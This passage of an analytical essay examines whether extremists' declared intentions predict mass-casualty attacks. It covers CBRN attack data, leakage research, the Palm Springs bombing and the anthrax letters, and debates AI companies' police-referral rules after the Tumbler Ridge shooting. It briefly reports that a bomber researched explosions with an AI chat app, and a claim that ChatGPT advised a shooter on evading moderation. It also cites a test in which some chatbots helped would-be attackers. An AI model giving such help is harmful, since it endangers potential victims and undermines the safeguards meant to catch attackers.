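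She cites recent al-Qaeda texts as evidence of the ambition. In a book that the group released in 2022, the late Abu Muhammad al-Masri wrote that al-Qaeda was seeking tactical nuclear weapons "to use them on American soil". In 2023 Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, wrote that only such weapons could deter its enemies and that al-Qaeda's use of them would depend on what the enemy did.

These texts show that senior members still want the weapons, or at least want readers to think so, but they are poor evidence of a programme. Al-Adel wrote that the terror such weapons cause is a deterrent, and a group can create some of that terror by publishing a book. The leaders also disagree about purpose, since al-Masri wanted to use the weapons and al-Adel mainly wanted to hold them. Al-Masri wrote in 2020 that they would be within reach in a few years, but as of 2026 no armed group is known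 to have a nuclear weapon.

Bergen and Harmouch disagree more about what stopped al-Qaeda than about what it wanted. Bergen emphasises the difficulty of making such weapons, while Harmouch points to the efforts of al-Qaeda's enemies. Aum's history supports Bergen, because Japanese police left the group largely alone for years and it still failed to make a biological weapon. Al-Qaeda's Afghan laboratories support Harmouch to some extent, because the invasion closed them before anyone could see what they would have produced. The Islamic State is harder to use as evidence for either view, since it had territory and money but was also fighting several armies.

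If vigilance had been the main obstacle, plots should have become more common after the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, but the public record shows no increase. This is only modest evidence against Harmouch, who points out that early work leaves faint traces and that American agencies now see less than they did.

Neither finds the past wholly reassuring. Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers that made the old fears exaggerated. He also takes the new warnings more seriously because they come from AI executives rather than politicians, but executives have their own interests, including making their products sound powerful.

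### How rare the attacks are

The University of Maryland keeps the most useful public records of attempts by armed groups and individuals to use CBRN weapons, and Binder (2025) summarises them in *Foundational Datasets*. The main database covers 1990 to mid-2024 and lists 593 events, from early plots to completed attacks, nearly all with a possible or known ideological motive. Of these events, 284 were attempted or completed attacks, and at least 65 of those attacks killed people through the effects of the weapon. In all, 546 people are known to have died, or about 16 a year worldwide, though the true figure is probably higher because Binder could not establish the number of deaths in 28 cases.

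About three-quarters of the events involved chemicals. Roughly half of the chemical efforts resulted in an attack, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones. The database lists only 28 biological attacks or attempts, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins, which are poisons that can't spread from person to person. A group that declares an interest in causing a pandemic is therefore describing a kind of attack that has almost no precedent in the database.

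Events of all kinds have generally become less common since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. Attacks have come in waves, caused by Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. Since 2021, every recorded attack has taken place in Russia or Ukraine.

The table below covers most of the ideologies in the database. It leaves out a small Sikh category and events with criminal, unknown or miscellaneous motives.

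| Ideology | Events | Attacks and attempts | Share of events that reached an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Environmental | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The last column is weak evidence of skill. The 100% for opponents of abortion probably means that nobody recorded the attacks they planned but never carried out, since it is hard to believe there were none. Police looked much harder for Islamist plots and caught more of them early, which would lower the Islamist figure. The counts also depend on what a researcher treats as one event. The database lists 27 attacks in Japan, while Danzig and colleagues estimate that Aum made 20 to 40 releases in 1990 alone.

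The database records a group's interest in a weapon only once somebody starts plotting, so al-Masri's book would not count as an event. Nobody knows how many groups have discussed such weapons and gone no further. Plotters themselves abandoned 32 of the recorded plots, and in at least 12 of these cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. An Islamic State cell in Sydney changed weapons twice but kept trying to kill people. It gave up on a chemical attack in 2017, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before police stopped it.

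### Ideology or resources?

The large number of Islamist events does not prove that Islamist ideology makes a group more likely to pursue these weapons. The database includes only groups and individuals that tried, not the far larger number that never did, so Binder's figures can't show what proportion tried. Differences in groups' size and funding also complicate the comparison.

Apocalyptic groups could pursue such weapons more often than other groups simply because more of them are large. Suppose that 20% of large groups and 2% of small ones pursue the weapons, whatever they believe. If half of apocalyptic groups are large, compared with a tenth of the others, then 11% of apocalyptic groups will pursue the weapons, compared with 3.8% of the rest. Apocalyptic belief would appear to make pursuit almost three times as likely, even though it had no effect. To rule this out, a researcher would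 have to compare groups of similar size, wealth and territory that held different beliefs, including groups that showed no interest in the weapons. Joyce and Fortna's study of rebel groups included groups that did not use terrorism, but Binder's data contain no equivalent comparison group.

The data suggest that circumstances strongly influence the use of chemical weapons. At least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43%, took place during an insurgency. Insurgents often have more money and more secure places to work than terrorist cells. Some of these attacks took place in Sri Lanka and Colombia, far from the main jihadist wars. The people behind the 56 ethnonationalist attacks were fighting for a nation, not trying to bring about an apocalypse. A group can use poison gas because it is losing a battle, without wanting to kill on a catastrophic scale.

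Beliefs may matter more for biological and nuclear weapons, which are of little use on a battlefield. Binder found that insurgents made very little serious effort to obtain them. Aum and al-Qaeda did make serious efforts, and both had aims that reached far beyond one country. But both also had money and trained scientists, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of their aims from that of their resources.

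### Attempts and successes

Statements by groups that had already killed were a fairly good guide to what they would attempt. An analyst who believed bin Laden's remark about religious duty would have expected the laboratories in Afghanistan. Asahara's intentions were harder to predict from his sermons, but the murders and the talk of sarin were enough to justify searching his buildings.

Even an explicit declaration has been a poor guide to whether a group will pursue mass casualties when the group has no record of violence. The Gaia Liberation Front wanted humanity to go extinct, the most extreme aim in Torres's typology, yet Binder found only two events of any kind with an environmental motive in more than three decades. Declarations also look more predictive in hindsight than they are, because researchers search the old speeches of groups that tried to get a weapon far more thoroughly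 than those of groups that didn't.

Statements were almost no help in predicting success. Bin Laden claimed to have chemical and nuclear weapons but never used either against the United States. Aum killed 21 people with sarin and denied using it. Aum's success depended on one capable chemist, several years with little police interference, and a weapon whose makers could tell whether it worked. Success didn't require an ideology either. Binder's separate database of individual perpetrators includes twelve people whose plots each killed at least five victims, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education.

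## Do lone attackers announce what they intend?

Lone attackers have no spokesman and seldom need a factory, so analysts have less to watch than they had with Aum or al-Qaeda. But most lone attackers do tell somebody what they intend. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2017) found that 55 lone-actor terrorists were generally bad at keeping secrets and had revealed their motives and capabilities months or even years ahead. The British defence think tank RUSI (2016) built a database of 120 lone actors across Europe and found that they had often announced their intent to commit a terrorist act. Nearly all of the research starts with people who attacked or tried to, so it is weaker support for taking declared goals seriously than it appears.

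### How often attackers tell someone

Mary Ellen O'Toole, then at the FBI, introduced the term "leakage" in a 2000 study of school shootings. She applied it to any clue a student gave, including doodles and tattoos, and found some leakage in every case. *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (Meloy and O'Toole, 2011) narrowed the term to telling a third party about an intent to harm a target. The third party can be a friend, the readers of a blog, or anyone who might find a diary before the attack. Threatening the target directly is a separate category.

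The best-known figures for terrorists come from *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014), which studied 119 people who had carried out or planned attacks. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) recounts its findings: other people knew about the extremist ideology in 79% of cases, family and friends knew of a specific intent to commit terrorism in 64%, and somebody knew details of the preparations in 58%. The table compares the 64% figure with results for other samples.

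| People studied | Number | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and near-attackers of US public figures | 83 | Threats about the target, usually to people they knew | 63% |
| Adult mass murderers | 30 | Leakage to a third party | 67% |
| Adolescent mass murderers | 34 | Threatening statements about the killing | 58% |
| School shooters | 37 | At least one person knew of the idea or plan | 81% |
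| Lone-actor terrorists | 119 | Family or friends knew of the specific intent | 64% |
| Lone-actor terrorists, later study | 111 | Any leakage | 85% |

The rates probably differ more because of definitions and small samples than because of the kind of attacker. The sample of adult mass murderers, for instance, had only 30 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 83%. The two terrorist samples may also overlap, since Paul Gill worked on both.

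Studies that include foiled plots can overstate how often plotters talk, because talking is one way to get caught. Suppose 200 people plan attacks and half of them tell someone. Police catch 40 of the talkers and 10 of the silent ones, 20 talkers and 20 silent ones carry out attacks, and the rest give up unnoticed. Researchers would find 90 cases, 60 of them talkers, and conclude that two-thirds of plotters tell someone.

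What attackers say also depends on who is listening. Rose and Morrison examined 31 people convicted in the United States over plots inspired by the Islamic State. They tended to express support for the group publicly, in writing and online. They more often revealed their intent and the details of their plans in conversation with people they believed were fellow sympathisers, some of whom were undercover FBI agents. Anyone who reads only public posts will therefore mostly see the least specific leakage. However, the sample leaves out attackers who died, and undercover agents have a strong reason to ask about plans.

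Some leakage comes too late to be useful. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, found that the man who murdered 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018 had shown 72% of the indicators on a standard checklist, but his only leakage came about a minute before the attack. Andrew Kehoe, who killed 45 people in the deadliest school massacre in American history, is not known to have told anyone what he planned. In 1927 he spent months wiring explosives under a Michigan school where he worked as a handyman. When neighbours heard explosions on his farm, he told them he was experimenting.

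### Making a threat and posing one

The people who threaten public figures are mostly not the people who attack them. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) describes a US Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 who attacked had threatened the target directly. However, about two-thirds of the 83 had suggested to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary, that they were considering an attack. Fein and Vossekuil conclude that investigators should ask whether a person poses a threat, regardless of whether that person has made one.

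The theory of costly signals helps explain the pattern, because people who mean to carry out a direct threat have more to lose by making it than people who don't. If the threat brings extra guards, a real attacker might lose the chance to attack, while someone who wants attention or help, or who only wants to frighten a politician, loses little.

Treating a direct threat as reassuring would still be a mistake. Even if 5% of attackers made direct threats, about one in nine samples of 43 attackers would include nobody who had. And if only one in 100,000 other people threatened the same target, such threats would be 5,000 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. The National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) lists five studies in which between 21% and 41% of people who directly threatened a public figure later approached one. Although approaching is not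 attacking, some of these people clearly did more than make threats. Fein and Vossekuil add that a quick response may have stopped some threateners, who would then be missing from any sample of attackers.

The same study found that attackers choose targets to suit their motives, which often have little to do with hating the victim. Several people who wanted fame considered governors or members of Congress before settling on the president or vice-president, who would bring them more attention. One would-be attacker said of his target, "I would have voted for him". An investigator who looked only for people who had said they hated the president would have missed him.

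### People who say such things and do nothing

In 1966 Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about going up the campus tower with a rifle and shooting people. That August he did so, killing 14 people. The psychiatrist had not reported the remark, and explained afterwards that students often made similar references to violence. He had misjudged Whitman, but he knew how often people talk this way and hurt nobody, which studies of attackers do not measure.

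Meloy and O'Toole acknowledge that the leakage studies had no comparison groups, and they call for research on people who leak and never attack. As the first section's example showed, the value of a declaration depends much more on how often harmless people make one than on the exact rate among attackers. If one harmless person in 100 makes such a declaration, instead of the one in 10,000 assumed there, the chance that someone who makes one will attack falls from about 0.6% to less than 0.01%.

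The Secret Service study allows a rough check. Fein and Vossekuil write that American officials and private security staff deal each year with thousands of people who show an inappropriate or unusual interest in a public figure. Even at only 2,000 a year, that would be 96,000 people over the study's 48 years, compared with 83 who attacked or came close. Even if officials had known about all 83 in advance, fewer than one in 1,000 of the people they dealt with would have been attackers or near-attackers. Some of the others may have been harmless only because somebody intervened.

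One study that Rose and Morrison describe compared school shooters with other students who had caused concern, and found five warning behaviours that were significantly more common among the shooters. These included steps towards carrying out an attack and a fixation on a person or cause. Leakage was not among the five, presumably because many of the other students had also said something alarming. Suppose a school district reviews 1,000 students, of whom ten will attack, and 80% of both groups have leaked. A student who has leaked is then no more likely to attack than one who has not. But if 70% of the future attackers have started preparing, and 7% of the others have done something similar, a student who has behaved this way has about a 9% chance of attacking, compared with 1% for the group as a whole. Leakage may be the best way to find people worth examining, but conduct is a better guide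 to which of them are likely to attack.

Newer research has produced richer records but has not yet filled the gap. Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale (2026), in *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)*, assembled more than 154,000 pages on 175 American mass shooters. They selected shooters who had leaked or shown other warning signs, so they caution against using the data to estimate how common those signs are. They plan to add other shooters in 2027, but the data would still exclude people who leaked but never attacked. *Assessing leakage-based mass shooting prevention* (2024) compares foiled with completed shootings, but all of its cases involved leakage. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* (November 2025) calls leakage perhaps the most critical warning sign, but notes that only a tiny fraction of people with the experiences and behaviour typical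 of mass shooters go on to commit a mass shooting.

Surveys could supply some of the missing information. *The Base Rate Study* questioned 2,108 members of the public and compared them with lone-actor terrorists, who were more likely to be unemployed, have criminal convictions and have a diagnosed mental disorder. A similar survey might measure how often people talk about attacks they never attempt, though future terrorists are too rare for it to find. If one person in 100 has told somebody about wanting to commit a massacre, a sample of 2,108 should include about 21 such people. If the rate is one in 10,000, the sample will probably include none, and researchers would need a far larger one.

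Even an accurate warning helps only if the person who hears it takes it seriously and acts. Gill (2019), in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, reports that 37.8% of the leaks led to no further action. In Finland, Matti Saari told his half-sister that he might go to his school and start shooting, and she thought he was joking. Police interviewed him in September 2008 about videos of himself firing a gun. They let him keep the gun because he had a licence, and he killed ten people the next day.

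### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and wrecking the building. The Washington Times (2025) reported that four other people were injured. The clinic's stored embryos survived. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, published that June, attributes the attack to his belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

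Prosecutors alleged that Bartkus had help from Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state who shared his views. The two met in online forums for anti-natalists, who think people should stop having children. According to the Justice Department, Park sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives and stayed with him from 25 January to 8 February. Three days before Park arrived, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions. Days before the attack, Park paid for another 90 pounds of the chemical.

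Park's public statements were milder than his alleged conduct. In March, after the first shipments and his stay with Bartkus, he asked on an anti-natalist forum whether anybody near Washington wanted to start some protests (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, 2025). Nobody replied publicly. Park died by suicide in custody on 24 June (Kent Reporter, *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*, 2025), so no court tested the allegations.

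Several people and companies could have seen part of what Bartkus was doing.

| Evidence | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|
| Videos of homemade explosives, posted over several years | Anyone watching his YouTube channel |
| Hostility to human life | Members of online forums |
| Questions about powerful explosions | Possibly the company running the AI application |
| Two weeks of "running experiments" in a garage | Relatives |
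| Deliveries of chemicals | Park, and possibly sellers and carriers |

Suppose that each of these signs was ten times as common among future bombers as among everyone else, and that the signs were independent. One alone would have meant little, because so few people become bombers, but three together would have been 1,000 times as common among future bombers. Nobody except Park is known to have been aware of three. The dates on the YouTube videos might even have reassured a viewer, since someone who has set off homemade explosives for six years without hurting anyone looks like a hobbyist.

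Ding and colleagues reported that the family raised no concerns with officials. The Palm Springs police chief, Andy Mills, told CNN that people in chat rooms "had to have known" that Bartkus was up to something and should have reported it, according to Campbell's *What we know about the man the FBI believes bombed a Palm*. Mills called this his opinion and did not identify anyone who knew of the plan. ABC News' *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* described messages, on accounts apparently belonging to Bartkus, that pointed to his plans, but those messages would have been easier to interpret after the bombing.

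The Justice Department does not name the AI application or describe its answers, so nobody can tell from its account how much the answers helped. Bartkus had apparently been experimenting for years, and Park supplied materials and possibly knowledge. Bartkus still relied on Park despite having the AI, which suggests that chemicals were harder for him to get than advice. His questions would have been useful to an investigator who already knew about the forums and the videos, but students and novelists also ask about explosions. An AI company has to decide which conversations to act on, as OpenAI did before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

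### A wide goal and a narrow target

Investigators linked Bartkus to a manifesto whose stated end goal was "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He attacked one clinic, which was closed at the time. In a recording he called in vitro fertilisation "kind of the epitome of pro-life ideology", but investigators had not said by June why he chose that clinic.

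His means explain much of the difference in scale. He could build a car bomb that would destroy a building, but nothing that would sterilise the planet. As with the assassins in the Secret Service study, his motive helps explain his choice of target, a fertility clinic, but it did not determine how many people he could kill.

Bartkus may also have wanted attention more than results. He tried to livestream the attack, and GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that he used media to give his actions meaning and connect them with earlier attacks. Brian Levin, who founded a centre for the study of extremism, saw a young man in suicidal despair who used an obscure philosophy to justify his death. Katherine Keneally of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, emphasised his belief that he was on a mission, according to WIRED's *IVF Clinic Bombing Suspect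 Was Linked to ‘Anti-Life’ Ideology*.

These explanations imply different things about what he would have done with a deadlier weapon. If Bartkus sincerely wanted to end life, he would have preferred a weapon that could kill a million people to a car bomb. If he mainly wanted to die in public, he might have had no use for such a weapon, and treatment for his despair might have prevented the attack. The bombing is consistent with both explanations, and Bartkus is dead, so he cannot be asked which is right.

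His declaration did prevent one mistake about his motive. Some religious people oppose in vitro fertilisation because clinics discard embryos, which they regard as human beings, and an observer who knew only the target might have suspected one of them. Their motive would be nearly the opposite of his, and would suggest different future targets. A maternity ward would be an obvious target for someone opposed to birth, but someone trying to protect embryos would have no reason to attack one.

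The scope of a belief is therefore a poor guide to the size of an attack, and most people with such beliefs never attack anyone. Bartkus called himself a "promortalist", someone who thinks it best for conscious beings to die soon, and he drew on efilism, an offshoot of anti-natalism named after "life" spelled backwards. According to GNET, nobody had previously linked efilism to violent extremism. Gary Mosher, a prominent efilist whom Bartkus had cited, shared much of his belief but, as far as anyone knows, not his intent. The Long Beach Post's *Efilism, the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online* reported that Mosher disowned Bartkus, saying "All causes have bad advocates".

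A small attack is weak evidence that the attacker had limited aims. Someone who hates one clinic and someone who hates all life might attack the same building if each had only a car bomb. If each had a pathogen that spreads from person to person, the first would have a reason to refuse it that the second lacks. Knowing that a poorly equipped person has a broad goal does little to help an analyst predict what they will do next month, but it helps more as their capability grows.

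### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury heard the case. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of his former colleagues never believed he was guilty.

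If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he never announced the attack, and his only declaration was false. The letters proclaimed death to America and Israel and praised Allah, but investigators thought he wanted to revive interest in an anthrax vaccine programme that had occupied much of his career and was in trouble. The first batch of letters also advised readers to take penicillin, and the second told them they had been exposed to anthrax, which suggests that the author was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

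Bruce Ivins was known to be capable of working with anthrax, because the army employed him to do it. He helped the FBI analyse the material from the 2001 anthrax letters. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his charge, but more than 100 other people had had access to its contents. Capability had narrowed the search from the US population to a small group of scientists, but if they had all seemed equally likely, each would have had less than a 1% chance of being the attacker. The FBI had earlier spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit.

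In 2000, Ivins told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The counsellor alerted colleagues and the police, but Ivins continued working with anthrax. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The plan concerned a different victim and crime, so no one could have predicted the anthrax letters from it. It was still strong evidence about someone with access to dangerous pathogens, and far more relevant to his employer than the same remark from a bank worker would have been.

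Planning against capability would have been useful here because it doesn't depend on guessing the staff's intentions correctly. If a laboratory lets nobody handle anthrax alone, theft becomes harder for a scientist who wants revenge, human extinction or more money for vaccines. The rule would inconvenience every honest scientist, but it would do less harm than a wrong accusation. It would not have stopped Bartkus, who had no employer to supervise his experiments.

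### Nihilistic violent extremism

Since early 2025 the FBI and federal prosecutors have used the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for some attackers who fit no familiar ideology. Court filings describe them as people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish for its collapse. Prosecutors have applied the term to 764, an online network whose members coerce children into harming themselves and producing sexual images. In September 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the Senate that a large share of the bureau's domestic terrorism investigations, which numbered about 1,700, concerned nihilistic violent extremists.

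Lawfare presented the Palm Springs bombing as a typical example of this kind of violence. The day after the attack, Akil Davis, head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". O'Toole, by then retired from the FBI, told CNN that the phrase meant a preoccupation with themes like violence, hopelessness and hatred. In its account of the case, the Justice Department names his particular beliefs and does not use the category.

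The category's main weakness is that it groups people who want different things. A nihilist thinks life has no meaning, whereas Bartkus thought suffering mattered so much that life should end. Keneally considered his views somewhat distinct from nihilism because of his sense of mission. A member of 764 who torments children to impress other members needs victims and an audience, and would lose both if humanity died out. Someone who wants society to collapse may expect to enjoy living in the ruins. These differences also affect prevention, because closing an online network might remove the 764 member's motive but would not change Bartkus's view of birth.

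Officials still have a practical reason to want a category for violence without a familiar cause. The teenager who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 had been referred to government prevention programmes three times, according to *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a December 2025 review. An official inquiry into how those programmes had handled him found that staff gave too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. Such a category lets officials classify cases like his and compare warning signs among people who may use the same websites, even if their motives differ.

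The category is much less useful for estimating how many people want a catastrophe. If 500 investigations carried the label and 490 concerned people who extort children, counting all 500 suspects as omnicidal would overstate the number fiftyfold, even if the other ten did want everyone dead. The FBI could keep the label and separately record what each suspect wanted to happen and whom, if anyone, they wanted to survive.

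## Can AI companies read intent from what users say?

Investigators usually have to work out an attacker's intent after the attack. An AI company may have the attacker's own words months earlier, because some people tell a chatbot things they would hide from their families. OpenAI had the attacker's messages before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and decided not to call the police.

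### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages (Van Dort, 2026, *Closing the Reporting Gap*). The company banned the account but did not refer the case to police. Its standard for a referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

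Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI's staff may have been right in June that nothing was imminent. Requiring imminent danger makes sense for police deciding whether to force their way into a home that night. It makes less sense for an AI company, which expects to see no more of a user's conversations after banning them. If the danger is real but months away, the review may be the last chance anyone has to pass on the evidence.

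OpenAI has since loosened its rule. The company now accepts that a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, but the risk must still be imminent and credible. Mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called this "cold comfort", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026).

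OpenAI's statement is probably true, but anyone who rereads those messages now knows what happened next. In a fairer test, reviewers would read them mixed with several hundred conversations from banned users who never hurt anyone, without knowing which were which. The test would also count how many harmless people OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria. OpenAI could also apply those criteria to its old bans. O'Leary's letter dates the work with outside experts to several months earlier, so OpenAI may have had better criteria before the shooting and not used them to recheck the June account.

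The change matters most when a user is vague. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI's system detected the threat and the company told the FBI, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). He had given a target, a means and a date, so even the old rule would presumably have covered him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, 박 reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026), although his lawyer said he didn't own the guns he had told ChatGPT about. OpenAI's reviewers had only his messages to go on, so only the police could check whether he had the guns.

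### What the lawsuits claim

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that thirty people who had been at the school filed more suits in September. The British Columbia government sued later that month. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province.

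The victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. They allege that the company's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations affected such decisions. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police.

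This dispute affects what other companies should learn from the case. If the investigators recommended a referral, they read the user correctly, and a better detection system would have made no difference. If they saw no credible planning, either the rule or their reading of the messages was wrong. Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right.

On 3 December 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California refused to keep the chat logs secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions, mainly for guidance on weapons. In a motion to dismiss that became public four days later, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Proctor (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the company has also argued that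 any case belongs in British Columbia. The court has yet to rule on either argument.

OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI cites these figures to answer claims about the chatbot's conduct, including a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. The figures are less helpful to OpenAI on whether it should have warned the police. Few users have probably received that many refusals, so the total looks like a strong sign of persistence. How strong a sign it is depends on how many of the refusals came before the June ban and how many concerned violence.

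According to OpenAI, she later complained about ChatGPT's newer versions and said she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. The stricter answers may have denied her some help, but they may also have sent her to a company that knew nothing about her. Chatbots differ widely in how they treat such users. In a test that Malwarebytes describes, only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI discouraged violence, while Perplexity and Meta AI helped would-be attackers in at least 97% of cases.

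### Forty attackers and 5,000 false alarms

In a hypothetical service with 500 million users, 50 will carry out an attack in the coming year. An automated system detects 80% of the 50 and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the other users. It therefore flags 40 future attackers, misses ten, and flags about 5,000 people who will not attack anyone. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users is an attacker, even though the system is extremely accurate and a flag multiplies the odds that a user is an attacker by 80,000.

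Real systems probably raise far more false alarms. A rate of one per 1,000 users would produce 500,000 false alarms, and reading them at twenty minutes each would take more than 90 full-time reviewers a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to examine.

Reviewers can still learn a lot about intent by reading the surrounding conversation and looking for patterns over time. A novelist's violent messages usually come with characters and a plot, while another user may keep mentioning the same real school. The table shows how two referral rules might apply to the 5,040 flagged users.

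| | Future attackers | Harmless users | Attackers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flags | 40 | 5,000 | 0.8% |
| Referrals if users must state target, means and timing | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Referrals under a more flexible rule | 28 | 500 | 5% |

The flexible rule catches 20 more attackers but also leads to 450 more referrals of harmless people, or more than 22 for each extra attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. If an officer visits, talks to the family and asks about guns in the house, most people would probably accept 22 unnecessary visits to prevent a massacre. If officers arrive with weapons drawn, one of those visits could end in a death.

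Police may also know about a gun licence or earlier calls to the same address, which a company cannot see. But they seldom know to ask for a user's conversations. Governments made only 28 emergency requests to OpenAI for user data in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. If the company doesn't volunteer what it has seen, usually no one will see both sets of evidence. Even when police have a warning, they may not act effectively, as Matti Saari's case in Finland showed.

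OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make about 800 a year, or roughly one for every million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders can't tell whether most of the people referred were planning murder or just writing about it. Many may have threatened one person, as the Florida man did, which is far more common than planning a massacre.

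OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. The report would be most useful if it said how many accounts the company flagged, how many it referred to the police, and what the police found. AI companies could also help fill the gap in research on leakage, because they can observe how often people who never attack anyone say the things that attackers say. A company could estimate this from a sample of conversations without identifying anybody.

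### Novelists and people asking for help

False alarms disproportionately affect people who have reasons to talk about violence, including crime writers, history students, survivors of assault, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who have unwanted thoughts of hurting their families. They lose some privacy when a stranger reads their conversations, even if the stranger dismisses the flag within a minute. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), users can appeal a ban and may get their account back, but an appeal can't undo a police visit prompted by a false alarm.

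Police referrals may also discourage people from asking for help. Suppose 10,000 people a year tell a chatbot about violent urges that frighten them, and it persuades 2,000 of them to see a doctor. If publicity about referrals halved the number who spoke up, 1,000 fewer people would get treatment. If treating 200 people prevents one attack, there would be five more attacks. Even if referrals led police to catch 20 more attackers and stop them all, those five attacks would cancel a quarter of the benefit.

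People planning attacks have more reason than novelists to hide their intentions. If publicity reduced the detection rate from 80% to 60% but left false alarms unchanged, the system in the example would catch 30 attackers instead of 40. A company should therefore expect its detection system to get worse as more people learn how it responds, unless it keeps improving the system.

A company also has options between ignoring a user and calling the police. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and may notify the parents of signs of acute distress. In April it announced a similar feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. Telling a relative may be better than calling the police when the probability of an attack is 5%, but it can also be dangerous. Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and half-brother. A warning might have saved them or led to a confrontation.

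### Referral rules and legal duties

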